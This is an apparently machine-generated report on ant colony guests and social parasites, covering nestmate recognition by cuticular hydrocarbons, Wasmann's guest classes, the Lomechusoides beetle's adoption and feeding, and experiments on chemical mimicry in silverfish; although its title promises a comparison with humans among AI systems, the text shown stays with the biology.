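# Social parasites and guests of ant colonies, and the comparison with humans among AI systems

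## Ant colonies and the outsiders that live in them

Ants are social insects that live in colonies made up of one or more queens, which lay the eggs, and workers, females that mostly do not breed. The workers forage, nurse the brood (eggs, larvae and pupae), and build and defend the nest. Biologists call a colony a superorganism when its members divide reproduction and labour so thoroughly that the whole functions much like one organism. The queen serves as the reproductive organs, and a worker, like a muscle cell, passes on her genes mainly by helping the whole survive and breed. The comparison is weakest at the boundary, because an animal's body is continuous tissue enclosed by skin, while a colony consists of separate insects that come and go through open entrances. Workers keep strangers out by reacting individually to each insect they meet.

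Many other species get past those workers. A myrmecophile (literally "ant-lover"), or simply a guest, is biologists' term for an animal of another kind that lives with ants for at least part of its life. In the encyclopaedia entry *Myrmecophiles*, Danoff-Burg uses the word whether the animal harms the ants, helps them or has no effect on them. Some specialists exclude any species that gives the ants something in return.

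### What a nest offers

Ant nests offer outsiders food, a steady climate and protection. In *The Intranidal Myrmecophiles of the Maltese Islands*, Cassar, Lapeva-Gjonova and Mifsud (2023) list defenceless larvae, harvested stores and piles of refuse as food sources. Temperature and humidity inside the nest vary little, and workers armed with mandibles, stings or formic acid keep predators away. An insect that the workers tolerate gets these benefits without contributing to them.

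A few guests also take the food that ants share among themselves. Workers of many ant species pass liquid food from mouth to mouth (trophallaxis), so what a forager drinks outside soon reaches ants that never left the nest. *The Bizarre, Beetle-Biased World of Social Insect Exploitation*, a Scientific American article by the entomologists Joe Parker and Taro Eldredge, describes a two-millimetre-long Japanese beetle, *Diartiger fossulatus*, that takes this food directly from the workers' mouths.

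Ant species with bigger colonies host more kinds of guest. Parmentier, De Laender and Bonte (2020) found this in *The topology and drivers of ant-symbiont networks across Europe*, which compared 96 European ant species and allowed for how closely they were related and how much each had been studied. They explain the pattern by comparing nests to islands: a large nest has more kinds of hiding place, probably lasts longer and supports guest populations big enough not to die out by chance. Red wood ants, which build large mounds in European forests, are an extreme case. A count cited in the review *The Role of Red Wood Ants (Formica rufa Species Group)* lists 125 guest species that depend on them. Individual guests are still scarce, often around one for every 5,000 ants according to Danoff-Burg.

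Most arthropods have never evolved to live in ant colonies. Parker (2016), in *Myrmecophily in beetles (Coleoptera)*, surveyed the orders of insects and their close relatives and found that 17 of the 19 orders with 5,000 species or fewer contain no guests of ants. Beetles evolved this way of life far more often than any other group, and two subfamilies of rove beetles account for much of the beetle total.

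### How workers tell nestmates from strangers

An insect's surface carries a thin layer of waxy compounds, called cuticular hydrocarbons, that keep the animal from drying out. In ants, they also identify the colony. Lenoir, D'Ettorre and colleagues (2001), in *Chemical Ecology and Social Parasitism in Ants*, describe them as mainly straight and branched chains of 23 to 32 carbon atoms that hardly evaporate. A worker therefore has to come very close to another insect to read them, usually touching it with her antennae.

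A worker ant recognizes nestmates by comparing another insect's surface scent with an internal template of how her own colony should smell. This requires a common colony scent, which ants produce by mixing their hydrocarbons. Workers store these compounds in a gland in the head and exchange them through trophallaxis (mouth-to-mouth food sharing), mutual grooming and physical contact. Experimenters tracked radioactively labelled compounds through colonies of the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger* and confirmed that individuals take on a uniform blend. In the same species, hydrocarbons affected recognition, but other surface fats did not.

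Workers learn the template shortly after they emerge from the pupa. The best evidence comes from artificial mixed groups. When researchers kept *Formica selysi* and *Manica rubida*, two species from different subfamilies, together, each picked up some of the other's compounds and they lived together without fighting. Workers therefore test whether other ants belong to the group they grew up in, whatever their species. In the tropical "ant gardens" of the Americas, two species share a garden but keep distinct scents. Workers there tolerate the partner colony, yet distinguish it from other colonies of the partner species. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the ants learn the partner's scent through familiarity. If so, an outsider could be accepted without resembling its hosts.

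The shared scent also changes over time and with the seasons as the proportions of its hydrocarbons shift. The colony members' scents change together because the ants keep exchanging these hydrocarbons. An outsider that matched its hosts perfectly in spring could therefore smell foreign by autumn unless it kept acquiring hydrocarbons from them or adjusted its own production to match.

A newly emerged worker has very little scent. A *Manica rubida* worker carries about 0.15 micrograms of hydrocarbon per milligram of body weight five hours after emergence, 0.3 two days later and 0.6 at one month. Foreign colonies accept newly emerged workers much more readily than they accept week-old ones, presumably because there is little on their surface to classify as foreign. Lenoir and colleagues call this condition chemical insignificance, and some adult outsiders exploit it too. Having so little hydrocarbon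 makes an insect hard to identify but also leaves it poorly protected against drying out.

This account fits some ants better than others. In 2001 Lenoir and colleagues still described the role of hydrocarbons as open to debate. They pointed to species such as *Pachycondyla apicalis*, whose workers do not practise trophallaxis and pass little scent to one another. Workers of such species may recognize one another individually.

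Ants treat an insect that fails the comparison as an intruder. Parker and Eldredge write that ants readily dismember and eat most intruders and drive out others. Parmentier and colleagues found more kinds of guest with ants that have large workers, and in earlier laboratory work three species of beetle survived better in the nests of larger ants, which suggests that small workers are better at finding and attacking intruders. The acceptance-threshold model addresses how much mismatch a colony should tolerate, given that a very strict colony would attack some of its own members.

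### The kinds of outsider

Ecologists sort close associations between species by who gains and who loses. A parasite gains at its host's expense, a commensal gains without helping or harming its host, and in a mutualism both partners gain. Ant colonies contain all three. Parmentier and colleagues searched 269 publications and found 722 species in Europe, excluding bacteria and plants, that are obligate associates of ants, meaning they cannot live without ants.

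| Class | Species in Europe | Way of life | Who gains, who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecialised guests | 413 | Look much like free-living relatives, fit poorly into the colony and may provoke attack | Guest gains; colony loses something or nothing |
| Specialised guests | 89 | Workers groom, feed or carry them | Guest gains; colony usually loses |
| Parasitoids | 33 | Larvae of wasps and flies that feed on ants, or possibly on other guests, and kill them | Parasitoid gains; its victim dies |
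| Tended insects | 80 | Aphids, scale insects, planthoppers and some caterpillars that supply sugary liquid | Both gain |
| Parasitic ants | 71 | Live off the labour or the nests of other ant species | Parasite gains; host loses |
| Parasitic worms | 22 | Live inside the ants' bodies | Worm gains; ant loses |
| Fungi | 14 | Infect ants, apart from one species that strengthens nest walls | Fungus gains and ant loses, with that one exception |

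Beetles and mites account for the most guest species, but some crickets, silverfish, flies, spiders and woodlice are also guests. The silverfish *Proatelurina pseudolepisma* lives with 34 ant species, the widest range in the European data. The median is two, among guests whose hosts researchers have identified exactly. Leaf beetles of the genus *Clytra* lay their eggs near ant trails, and workers carry the eggs home. The larvae eat refuse in the nest, protected by a case of soil and secretions that the ants' jaws cannot get through. Of the nine European butterfly and moth species in the count, three are tended insects whose caterpillars give ants food in exchange for protection, and six are guests that live as parasites or commensals.

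Ant specialists use "social parasite" to mean a social species that lives off another, such as an ant that exploits other ants. Researchers who study beetles, Parker among them, extend the term to any animal that burdens a colony or exploits its social life, because they regard the colony as a single "superorganismal" host. The narrower sense usefully distinguishes slave-making ants from rove beetles. It covers four ways of life. In temporary parasitism, a queen takes over a foreign colony and uses its workers until her own daughters have replaced them. Slave-making ants start in the same way but keep raiding other nests for pupae, which become workers that do most of the colony's tasks. Inquilines settle permanently in the host's nest, and in the extreme form their queens produce breeding offspring but no workers. A fourth group builds its nest inside that of another species and raises its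 own brood there. Social parasitism is uncommon among ants. Lenoir and colleagues counted about 220 parasitic species among the more than 10,000 ant species known in 2001.

Ants also tend some partners that benefit the colony in return. Aphids and their relatives drink plant sap and excrete the surplus as honeydew, which is mostly sugar. Ants collect the honeydew, guard the aphids and keep them clean. In the tropics, ants have many more mutualists, including fungi they cultivate and plants they defend. Parker notes that beetles, though successful as guests, seem to have produced no mutualists, probably because they have no by-product like honeydew to offer.

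The labels in the last column of the table are uncertain, because nobody has measured how much many of the guests harm the colony. "Commensal" often means only that no harm has been found. Danoff-Burg regards guests in general as nest parasites, since workers feed beetles food that would otherwise go to ant larvae, but also allows that some highly adapted species may benefit their hosts for part of their lives.

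### How many species there are

The figure of 100,000 species found in the literature is only suspected, and no catalogue lists nearly that many. Cassar and colleagues give it as the upper estimate for guests worldwide, of which only a tenth would be obligate. *Community Sampling and Integrative Taxonomy Reveal New Species and Host Specificity*, a study of beetles that live with army ants, reports a range of 10,000 to 100,000 arthropod species. Parker, citing work from 1996, gives 10,000, and Parmentier and colleagues repeat a rough estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 for parasites in ant nests. The disagreement looks real, because Parker's figure covers species that depend on ants "to some degree". If the low figures covered only obligate species, they could be consistent with the high one, since a tenth of 100,000 is 10,000.

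By contrast, the first comprehensive list, which the Austrian entomologist Erich Wasmann published in 1894, had more than 1,000 species, and the European total of 722 comes from the region with by far the best records. Many tropical species surely haven't been described yet. But *Arboreal Ant Colonies as 'Hot-Points' of Cryptic Diversity for Myrmecophiles* warns that the supposed tie to ants often rests on indirect and unreliable evidence, and some listed species may have to be removed. It is safe to say that there are thousands of species, but any more precise figure is a guess.

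### What becomes of an outsider

How a colony treats an outsider is a separate question from who gains from the association. The most familiar cases have three outcomes. The colony protects or cultivates a tended partner, such as an aphid, because it yields something. A tolerated mimic survives because the colony mistakes it for a member. Prey is killed or eaten once the colony detects it, or once the colony gains more by eating it than by keeping it. An aphid can therefore go from tended partner to prey without changing, if the ants come to need meat more than sugar. Catalogues of guests omit insects that died at the entrance, because they list the lineages that succeeded.

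These three leave out a fourth outcome, in which workers detect the outsider, or could detect it, but leave it alone. This may be the most common outcome among species that live in nests. Wasmann called such guests indifferently tolerated, and distinguished them from true guests, which ants feed and groom, and from persecuted ones. Parker states that most guests are intruders that the ants either largely ignore or recognise and treat aggressively, while Danoff-Burg claims that most are well integrated into the colony. The European count of 413 unspecialised guests and 89 specialised ones favours Parker, although its compilers admit that the biology of most of these species is too poorly known to group them firmly. *Do well-integrated species of an inquiline community have a lower brood predation* reports that all the dependent species living with red wood ants are unspecialised except for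 one rare beetle.

Ant crickets of the genus *Myrmecophilus* vary widely in how they get along with their hosts. In Malta, Cassar and colleagues always found *Myrmecophilus ochraceus* under the stone covering a nest and never in soil from the deeper chambers; its hosts ignore it. *Myrmecophilus quadrispinus*, which has spread around the world with invasive ants, is a poor mimic. Its hosts often attack it, and it survives by running away. Foster (2023), in a review of *The Guests of Ants* by the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Christina Kwapich, reports that *Myrmecophilus albicinctus* looks nothing like an ant but gets its hosts to feed it by drumming on their mouthparts until they regurgitate.

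Danoff-Burg notes that ants indifferent to a guest will still attack it if it becomes too conspicuous, forceful or bothersome. Indifference is hard to tell from successful mimicry by observation alone. A worker that walks past a silverfish may have smelled nothing foreign, or she may have smelled a stranger and not reacted, and the two cases imply quite different things about how secure the silverfish is.

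Writers since Samuel Butler, who in the nineteenth century likened people among machines to aphids, have proposed much the same outcomes for humans. Judging the comparison first requires knowing how ants treat their outsiders, so this report covers the biology before the comparison.

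## Observing guests in the nest: feeding, appeasement and avoidance

Biologists first learned how ants treat their guests by watching them in opened nests and in artificial nests under glass. Erich Wasmann, who compiled the first list of guests, watched them for three decades and published more than 200 papers on the subject, most about one beetle species.

Wasmann divided guests into three classes by how the ants treat them. Workers attack persecuted guests (synechthrans), which mostly live in the litter or soil around a nest and raid it for food. Indifferently tolerated guests (synoeketes) live inside the nest on refuse and other nest material and have little to do with the ants. True guests (symphiles) usually depend on one host species. Danoff-Burg still uses these classes, but adds a simpler division into integrated and non-integrated guests because some species fit more than one of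 the three.

### Did ants evolve an instinct to keep guests?

Wasmann was puzzled that workers lick, feed and carry the true guests even though these animals eat the colony's brood. He defended his explanation in a short book, *Die Gastpflege der Ameisen* ("The Care of Guests by Ants", 1920). Reichensperger's sympathetic review, *Symphilie, Amikalselektion, Trophallaxis und fremddienliche Zweckmäßigkeit*, sets out the book's two main claims. The first is that ants had acquired inherited instincts to adopt and tend particular species of guest, which had branched off from the instinct to care for brood. The second is that ants had bred their guests by acting on these instincts. In his account, which he called amical selection, workers took better care of the individuals whose secretions or behaviour they found most agreeable, and over many generations this produced the elaborate glands and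 hair tufts of the true guests. He also believed that constant licking directly stimulated the licked parts to develop further.

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler thought that ants needed no special instinct to care for their guests. In *A Study of Some Ant Larvæ* (1918) he coined the word trophallaxis for a two-way exchange in which nurses feed the larvae and lick up the saliva or other fluids that some larvae give off. *Trophallaxis*, a later account of the behaviour, quotes him describing these exchanges as "clearly cooperative and mutualistic relationships". If workers tend larvae partly for these fluids, a beetle that gives off something similar will get similar care. Wheeler compared the ants' attachment to their guests with his aunts' fondness for cats, parrots and monkeys, and Reichensperger asked in a footnote whether an aunt kissing her parrot would also count as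 trophallaxis.

Wasmann accepted that ants and larvae exchange food. According to Büschkamp's *Wheelers Trophallaxis und Ursprung der Insektenstaaten*, he even added cases to Wheeler's list but rejected the theory built on them.

Wheeler's best objection was that it is hard to see how colonies that raise Lomechusoides, the beetle Wasmann studied most, could pass on an instinct to do so. These colonies lose some of their brood to the beetle and rear others as pseudogynes, malformed workers that cannot reproduce. Wasmann replied that a colony still has ample opportunity to breed early in an infestation. That explains how a harmful instinct might survive for a while, but not why it would spread, since a colony that ignored or killed the beetles should leave more offspring.

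Wasmann also had experimental evidence, though it was weaker than he thought. He put the beetle *Dinarda maerkelii* into a colony of the ant *Formica sanguinea* that already housed a related beetle, *D. dentata*. The ants attacked the newcomer, and he concluded that they had an inherited tolerance for *D. dentata* alone. *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Dinarda dentata* points out that moving *D. dentata* from one *F. sanguinea* colony to another would have had much the same result. A newly introduced beetle apparently needs time to adjust its scent to its new hosts, so the attack may not have depended on the beetle's species.

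In 1948 Karl Hölldobler reviewed all the evidence. He accepted Wasmann's facts but concluded that the evolutionary interpretation lacked a logical foundation. He argued that guests supply stimuli to which ants already respond in dealing with one another, and he called the beetles "psychoparasites". This agreed with Wheeler's main point, that guests exploit behaviour ants already had. The feeding experiments described below give less support to Wheeler's idea of a mutual exchange of food. Wasmann was probably right that the care given to these beetles derives from brood care. Wasmann and Wheeler had both rejected Karl Escherich's suggestion that true guests are simply parasites, which is now the usual view. Reichensperger agreed with them and called the relationship a mutualism, but he conceded in the same work that the supposed instinct often harmed the ants that had it.

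### How one beetle gets itself carried in

The beetle at the centre of the dispute is *Lomechusoides strumosus*, a rove beetle that lives mainly with *Formica sanguinea*. For more than a century most writers called it *Lomechusa* and used *Atemeles* for a related genus, which taxonomists now call *Lomechusa*. To avoid confusion, the two are called *Lomechusoides* and *Atemeles* here.

Wasmann described many encounters between Lomechusoides and its hosts but never the adoption itself. Hölldobler, Kwapich and Haight (2018) described it in *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Lomechusoides strumosus*, using observations mostly from 1966 to 1969. They collected beetles from ant nests in Franconia, Germany, and released them outside the entrances of laboratory nests made of plaster. To count contacts, they also put beetles into small glass jars, each with ten workers that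 had never met them, and watched for 15 minutes.

The first workers to reach a beetle are often somewhat aggressive. The beetle stretches its legs out sideways, holding its thick upper legs almost level, and turns and waggles as an ant comes near. The ant usually touches a leg first and licks it. Meanwhile the beetle bends backwards to reach the ant with the tips of its antennae, which are packed with chemical sense organs.

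The beetle then curls up its abdomen and points the tip at the ant. Workers that had been aggressive often begin to lick the tip, where a white droplet frequently appears, probably from the hindgut. Sometimes a clearer fluid also seeps from a gland on the side. Hölldobler and colleagues treat these sources together as appeasement glands. In the jar trials, ants touched the tip of the abdomen most, followed by the legs.

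After 5 to 20 minutes the beetle unrolls its abdomen and gives the ants full access to tufts of golden hair along its sides. The adoption glands open through pores between these hairs. Once an ant reaches the glands, she grips the beetle by a tuft and lifts it. The beetle folds its legs and antennae tightly against its body, like a pupa, and the ant carries it into the nest, where it ends up in the brood chamber. Some beetles walk in by themselves, and a worker may still pick them up inside.

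Earlier observers thought the beetle raised its abdomen to spray the ants from a large defence gland near the tip, which produces irritant quinones and a volatile hydrocarbon. The 2018 study changed that interpretation, because Hölldobler and colleagues could easily smell the spray when the beetles met other ant species but hardly ever noticed it with the host ants. Danoff-Burg describes some guests as using three chemicals in turn, to defend themselves, appease the ants and bring about adoption. Lomechusoides seems to skip the defensive chemical with its usual hosts.

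They also corrected the entomologist Karl Jordan's 1913 account of the anatomy. Jordan had correctly shown that the golden hairs have nerves and glands attached to them, and had discovered the defence gland, but he misdescribed the cells of the adoption gland and missed one of the glands near the tip. The dense glands and hairs on the legs seem to be peculiar to Lomechusoides. Atemeles has far fewer gland cells on its legs and no tufts, although its abdominal glands are much the same.

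A guest beetle has to gain acceptance from more than one colony in its life. Lomechusoides matures in the nest where it grew up, then moves to another *F. sanguinea* colony, where it mates with beetles from elsewhere. Some then move again, to the colony where their larvae will grow up. Atemeles also changes host species. It grows up with *Formica*, moves in autumn to nests of *Myrmica*, a different genus of ant, and returns to *Formica* in spring. *Myrmica* keeps brood through the winter and *Formica* does not, so the move gives the beetle food while it matures. The beetle arrives at each new nest without the local scent, so its first acceptance there can hardly depend on smelling like the colony.

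### Food from the workers, and brood as prey

Wasmann dyed the ants' food and found the dye inside dissected beetles, which showed that the ants feed them. To measure how much food the beetles get, Hölldobler and colleagues fed workers honey water labelled with radioactive phosphorus, washed them, and put ten of them in a box with two beetles. After a day, beetles kept with workers from their own host nest carried about as much labelled food as the workers did, but those kept with workers from a foreign colony had only 10.4% as much as their hosts. A beetle can get some food from strangers almost at once, but it takes longer to get as much as they do. The most likely reason is that beetles pick up the colony's scent during close contact.

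The next experiment tested whether any food passes from the beetles back to the ants. Each of four beetles that had eaten labelled food spent 48 hours with five unfed ants. The ants took up only about 4% of the average amount in the beetles. Other fed beetles, when touched with a soft brush, exuded a whitish, slightly radioactive secretion from the abdominal tip. The small amount that reached the ants probably came from such droplets or from faeces. This is poor support for Wheeler's exchange, at least as nutrition, though the droplets may still matter a great deal as a signal.

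The two beetles beg differently. Atemeles uses its forelegs to stimulate an ant to regurgitate, while Lomechusoides reaches for the ant's lower lip with its mouthparts instead. These carry dense bristles and a brush-like fringe that may help trigger regurgitation. The ant often keeps her jaws closed while feeding Lomechusoides, much as she does when feeding a larva. At other times she opens them wide and folds her antennae back, as she would for an adult nestmate. Nobody knows whether the beetle gets different food in the two postures.

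Beetle larvae do even better than adults at getting food. In earlier tracer work, published in 1967, Bert Hölldobler found that nurses gave the larvae of both genera more food than they gave the host's own larvae. He also found that adult Atemeles got more than worker nestmates. Hölldobler and colleagues suggest that the same might hold for adult Lomechusoides, but their own figures show only an equal share.

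They propose that the beetles exaggerate the signal by which ant brood elicits care. Workers respond to it more strongly than to the brood's own signal, so they carry the adult beetle to the brood chamber and feed it there. The chamber holds the best food and the easiest prey in the nest. The adult beetles take food from the workers and also eat ant brood, and according to Danoff-Burg, the larvae of such guests attack ant larvae even while nurses are present.

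Beetle pupae lie hidden in the soil of the nest in cells covered with dirt, and workers that find them usually throw them out. This fits Wasmann's theory badly, because an instinct for rearing this particular beetle should lead workers to care for its pupae too. Workers could easily fail to do so if they are instead responding to a signal that larvae and adults give off and pupae perhaps do not.

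The damage to the colony is less certain than the predation. Wasmann found many pseudogynes, and far fewer winged males and queens, in colonies that housed Lomechusoides. Hölldobler and colleagues think the likely cause is that the beetles divert food and the ant larvae starve. The British entomologist Horace Donisthorpe could not confirm the link between beetle larvae and pseudogynes, though by his own account he had much less data than Wasmann. According to a translator's note in *The Social World of the Ants*, Donisthorpe considered the corresponding claim about Atemeles definitely disproved. Nobody in this dispute compared infested colonies with similar colonies after removing the beetles from the latter, so the evidence that the beetles reduce the number of queens and males is only correlational.

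### Living by avoidance

*Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles* quotes Wasmann, who wrote in 1895 that joining an overpowering enemy as a friend is the most successful tactic. He thought *Dinarda*, which is less closely tied to the brood than *Lomechusoides*, was still on its way to the highest stage of life with ants. The large majority of guests in the European count are unspecialised, which doesn't suggest that guests are generally progressing towards that stage. Many of these unspecialised species seem to survive because workers rarely manage to catch or hurt them.

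Some guests may need only small size and speed to avoid the ants. The tiny rove beetles *Amidobia talpa* and *Oxypoda haemorrhoa* live in anthills, where they feed on debris and other small animals, and *Comparative larval ultramorphology of some myrmecophilous Aleocharinae* suggests that the ants probably overlook them. Both also readily eat ant larvae, a habit more typical of Wasmann's persecuted guests. The larvae of *Thiasophila angulata*, another beetle with a similar way of life, look no different from those of relatives that live without ants, so this kind of avoidance may require very little new anatomy.

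Other guests rely on armour. Danoff-Burg describes a teardrop-shaped body, common among rove beetles that live with ants, with overlapping hard plates and a small head and limbs. When an ant attacks, a guest with this kind of defensive body pulls its legs into grooves and plays dead until the ant leaves. *Nymphister kronaueri*, a beetle that lives with army ants, can withdraw its legs and head completely. The biologist Daniel Kronauer told Knowable Magazine that such beetles are "like little tanks", with no point for the ants to attack. *N. kronaueri* travels by clinging to a worker ant, and its size and shape match the bulbous rear part of the ant's body.

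Army ants have an unusually wide range of guests. A 2010 study cited by Knowable Magazine listed more than 300 animal species that depend on the army ant *Eciton burchellii*. Different guests use different parts of these very large colonies, including the refuse heaps and marching columns, and many never need to go near the brood.

Keeping their distance also helps guests in ordinary nests. A guest at the edge gives up the richest food but depends less on one host. Beetles of the genus *Pella* hunt ants or eat dead ones along the trails and refuse heaps of *Lasius fuliginosus*. In California, *Platyusa sonomae* lives at the edge of the nests of velvety tree ants, does not groom them, and matches their scent imperfectly. *Sceptobius lativentris* lives inside the same ants' nests and grooms them to pick up their scent. According to Knowable Magazine, *Platyusa* could probably adapt more easily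 than *Sceptobius* to the nests of similar ants.

The oldest of these defences in rove beetles is chemical. Their short wing cases leave much of the abdomen exposed, and free-living species protect it with a gland that sprays repellents. In some guests, the gland has evolved to produce substances that resemble the ants' scent or alter the ants' behaviour. Lomechusoides, which workers carry and feed, still has a working defence gland for use against ants that are not its hosts.

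*The tarantulas that decided to live with ants* (Pompozzi, 2026) describes a search for ant-eating spiders in Argentina's Monte desert that led researchers to excavate 45 nests of the leaf-cutting ant *Acromyrmex lobicornis*. Sixteen nests contained tarantulas, almost 70 in all, with 24 in one nest. They belong to an unnamed species of the genus *Catumiri* and grow to a body length of only about 1.5 centimetres. The researchers found adult females, immature males and many young, including newly hatched spiderlings beside an adult female, so accidental visits are unlikely to explain the tarantulas' presence.

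Observers did not see the ants attack the spiders. One female walked along the ants' trail among the workers, and in one case a tarantula entered an active nest unhindered. It is unclear where such spiders fit among Wasmann's classes. They resemble tolerated guests, but they could be using the tunnels only for shelter from the hot, dry surface. Counting spiders in similar burrows without ants would help show whether they are attracted to the ants or to good burrows.

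### Acceptance without a known cause

The workers left the tarantulas alone on the occasions observed, but this does not show whether the workers had smelled a stranger. The same problem arises with *Attacobius nigripes*, a second spider from the same ants' nests, which rides on the workers' backs. In Diario UNO's *La vida secreta de las arañas que “cabalgan” sobre hormigas en Mendoza*, Pompozzi offers borrowed scent as one hypothesis but says it would not explain the riding.

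Even in well-studied cases, it is unclear why ants accept their guests. Guests newly placed in a nest often lick or scrape the ants vigorously, and Danoff-Burg reports that this frequently stops the attacks. The guest may be taking on the ants' scent, or the touch itself may calm them. Similarly, the workers that fed familiar Lomechusoides generously may have been responding to a scent the beetles had acquired, or have learned to accept the beetles' own scent.

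Some guests walk in short bursts as ants do. This may deceive the workers, but Danoff-Burg considers it equally possible that the resemblance protects the guest from birds that follow army ants, so the gait alone can mislead an observer about its function.

The glands are also hard to interpret from behaviour alone. A worker becomes calmer after licking the beetle's abdominal tip, but she has also touched its legs and had several minutes to get used to it. Hölldobler and colleagues say the beetles "most likely" mimic a brood signal, but they did not identify the substance. The biologist Christoph von Beeren told Knowable Magazine that researchers know almost nothing about what most of these glands produce. To find out which signal matters, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others the same, for instance by removing a guest's scent and offering the same animal to the same ants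 again.

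## Measuring and removing scent: tests of chemical mimicry

Researchers have compared the scents of guests and their hosts since the 1980s, but only a few have changed a guest's scent to see whether the ants treat it differently. Both kinds of study start by measuring the waxy hydrocarbons on each insect's surface.

### How chemists measure and compare scents

To collect the scent, a chemist soaks an insect in a solvent, usually hexane, for about ten minutes. The chemist then puts a small drop of the extract into a gas chromatograph, an oven containing a very thin coiled tube 20 to 30 metres long. As the oven heats up, the compounds vaporise and a stream of gas carries them through the tube. Heavier compounds generally take longer, so the compounds come out at different times and each produces a peak on a chart. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into fragments, which help to identify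 them. The area under a peak shows how much of the compound the insect carried. Chemists add a known quantity of a reference compound to the sample so they can convert this area into nanograms.

Researchers usually turn these quantities into shares of the total, then compare ant and guest using a measure called Bray-Curtis dissimilarity. For shares, they take the smaller of the two values for each compound, add these up and subtract the sum from 1:

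dissimilarity = 1 − Σ min(aᵢ, gᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of compound i in the ant's scent and gᵢ its share in the guest's. Suppose an ant's scent consists of three compounds in shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and a guest has the same compounds at 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The smaller share of each compound is 40, 30 and 20 per cent, which add up to 90 per cent, so the dissimilarity is 0.10. It is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for scents with no compound in common. Many papers report similarity instead, which is 0.90 in this example.

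The measure treats all compounds alike, but ants may not, so two guests with the same similarity could smell quite different to a worker. A guest with shares of 50, 30 and 10 per cent, plus 10 per cent of a compound that the ant lacks, would also have a similarity of 0.90. *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that carpenter ants attacked even nestmates that carried a single foreign compound, and that another ant, *Formica exsecta*, seems to recognise nestmates by only some of their compounds.

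Shares also leave out the total amount of scent. A guest with a hundredth of the ant's scent in the same proportions would have a dissimilarity of 0, although a worker might smell nothing on it. Researchers therefore also have to measure the amount, and correct it for body size, to tell chemical mimicry (resemblance to the host's scent) from chemical insignificance (too little scent for the host to classify as foreign). The choice of correction can change the result. In *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles*, beetles that look like ants carried about as much scent as their hosts per milligram of body weight, but less per unit of estimated body surface.

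### Where a guest's scent comes from

A guest can make the host's compounds itself or acquire them from the ants, as the beetle *Sceptobius* does by grooming its hosts. Older papers and some recent ones call acquired mimicry "chemical camouflage".

von Beeren and colleagues looked for acquired scent in *Malayatelura ponerophila*, a silverfish that steals food from the Southeast Asian army ant *Leptogenys distinguenda*. They coated 60 newly emerged workers with a hydrocarbon containing heavy hydrogen, which served as a label because it is easy to tell apart from the insects' own compounds. They then kept these workers for three days with 100 untreated older workers, 21 silverfish and 10 woodlice. The silverfish ended up with a median of 44.6 nanograms of the label per square millimetre of body surface. The coated workers still had 46.2, and the untreated workers had picked up only 10.6. The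 woodlice had almost none, although their surface held the compound well when the researchers applied it directly. Living in the same nest was therefore not enough to transfer the label. The silverfish probably got it by rubbing against young workers, which they often do.

Silverfish also lost scent when the researchers separated them from the ants. The median fell from 55 nanograms of hydrocarbons per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine. The movement of the label from ants to silverfish makes it unlikely that the silverfish make the compounds themselves and stop when no ants are near.

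Parmentier, Gaju-Ricart and colleagues (2022), in *Chemical and behavioural strategies along the spectrum of host specificity*, used moulting to test whether silverfish living with ants make the ants' scent themselves. Silverfish keep moulting as adults, and they shed their old hydrocarbons with the skin. If a silverfish moults away from the ants and still smells like them, it has probably made the scent itself.

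Two species that live with harvester ants (*Messor*) passed this test. For *Tricholepisma aureum*, average similarity to the host colony was 0.68 straight from the nest and 0.77 after moulting in isolation. For *Neoasterolepisma crassipes*, the figures were 0.71 and 0.66. By contrast, *N. curtiseta*, which lives with many kinds of ant, had a similarity of 0.48 to its *Camponotus* hosts in the nest but only 0.10 after moulting. It then had its own scent, which was much the same whichever host it came from.

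This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had just two moulted animals for each combination of silverfish and host. The harvester-ant silverfish could also have recovered some of the old scent by rubbing against the shed skin or eating it. But that should have left them with less scent than before, and the amount hardly changed.

Silverfish that make their own scent may still need to pick up some from the colony. A general harvester-ant scent would help a silverfish entering a strange nest, but it can probably match that colony's particular blend only through contact. *N. wasmanni* also usually lives with harvester ants, but five specimens from a carpenter ant nest had a scent similar to that of the carpenter ants.

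von Beeren and colleagues argue that acquiring scent is the easier route for animals only distantly related to ants. A worker's scent is a complex mixture, and a guest that made its own version could hardly keep up as the colony's blend changed. Caterpillars of one large blue butterfly make a simpler scent like that of ant brood, which probably varies less between colonies.

How a guest gets its scent also affects how its host can evolve to resist it. If the guest makes the compounds itself, ants that detect small differences between its scent and the colony's have an advantage. If it takes them from the ants, there may be no difference to detect, and the ants would do better to stop the guest from taking them.

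### Removing the scent

To test whether this acquired scent protects *Malayatelura*, von Beeren and colleagues isolated some of the silverfish for six or nine days, then put them one at a time into a laboratory nest with 200 workers from their own colony. For each silverfish, the researchers classified 50 consecutive encounters, counting chasing, snapping, stinging and seizing as aggression.

Workers seized 4% of the 53 silverfish that had stayed with the ants, 26% of the 38 that had spent six days alone and 20% of the 15 that had spent nine. Much of this difference comes from one colony, whose workers seized all eight of their isolated silverfish. But workers in all four colonies were more aggressive towards isolated silverfish than towards the others. In one colony, the researchers measured the same animals' scent after the test and confirmed that the isolated ones had less of it and that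 it matched the workers' scent less closely.

Isolation could have weakened the silverfish or given them a foreign smell, so the researchers ran two controls. First, they isolated more silverfish for six days, then placed some with 50 newly emerged workers for 24 hours before the test. Those placed with workers smelled more like the colony and were attacked less than those taken straight from isolation. Second, the researchers isolated ant workers, which make their own hydrocarbons. After nine days away, these workers received five aggressive acts in 2,777 encounters, compared with three in 2,282 for workers that had never left.

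This is good evidence that losing the host's scent leads to attacks, but it is less clear which aspect of the scent matters. In most colonies, the number of compounds, their proportions and their total amount all changed together. The isolated silverfish also avoided the ants more often, and a fleeing animal may provoke workers to attack. A day with young workers could have both restored the silverfish's scent and made them less likely to flee.

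Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than a correlation between resemblance and acceptance. A guest that ants tolerate can spend more time touching them and picking up their scent, so acceptance may cause the resemblance. Collectors also seldom find the guests that smelled wrong and died. In the experiment, the researchers decided which silverfish would lose their scent, so earlier acceptance by the ants cannot explain the difference.

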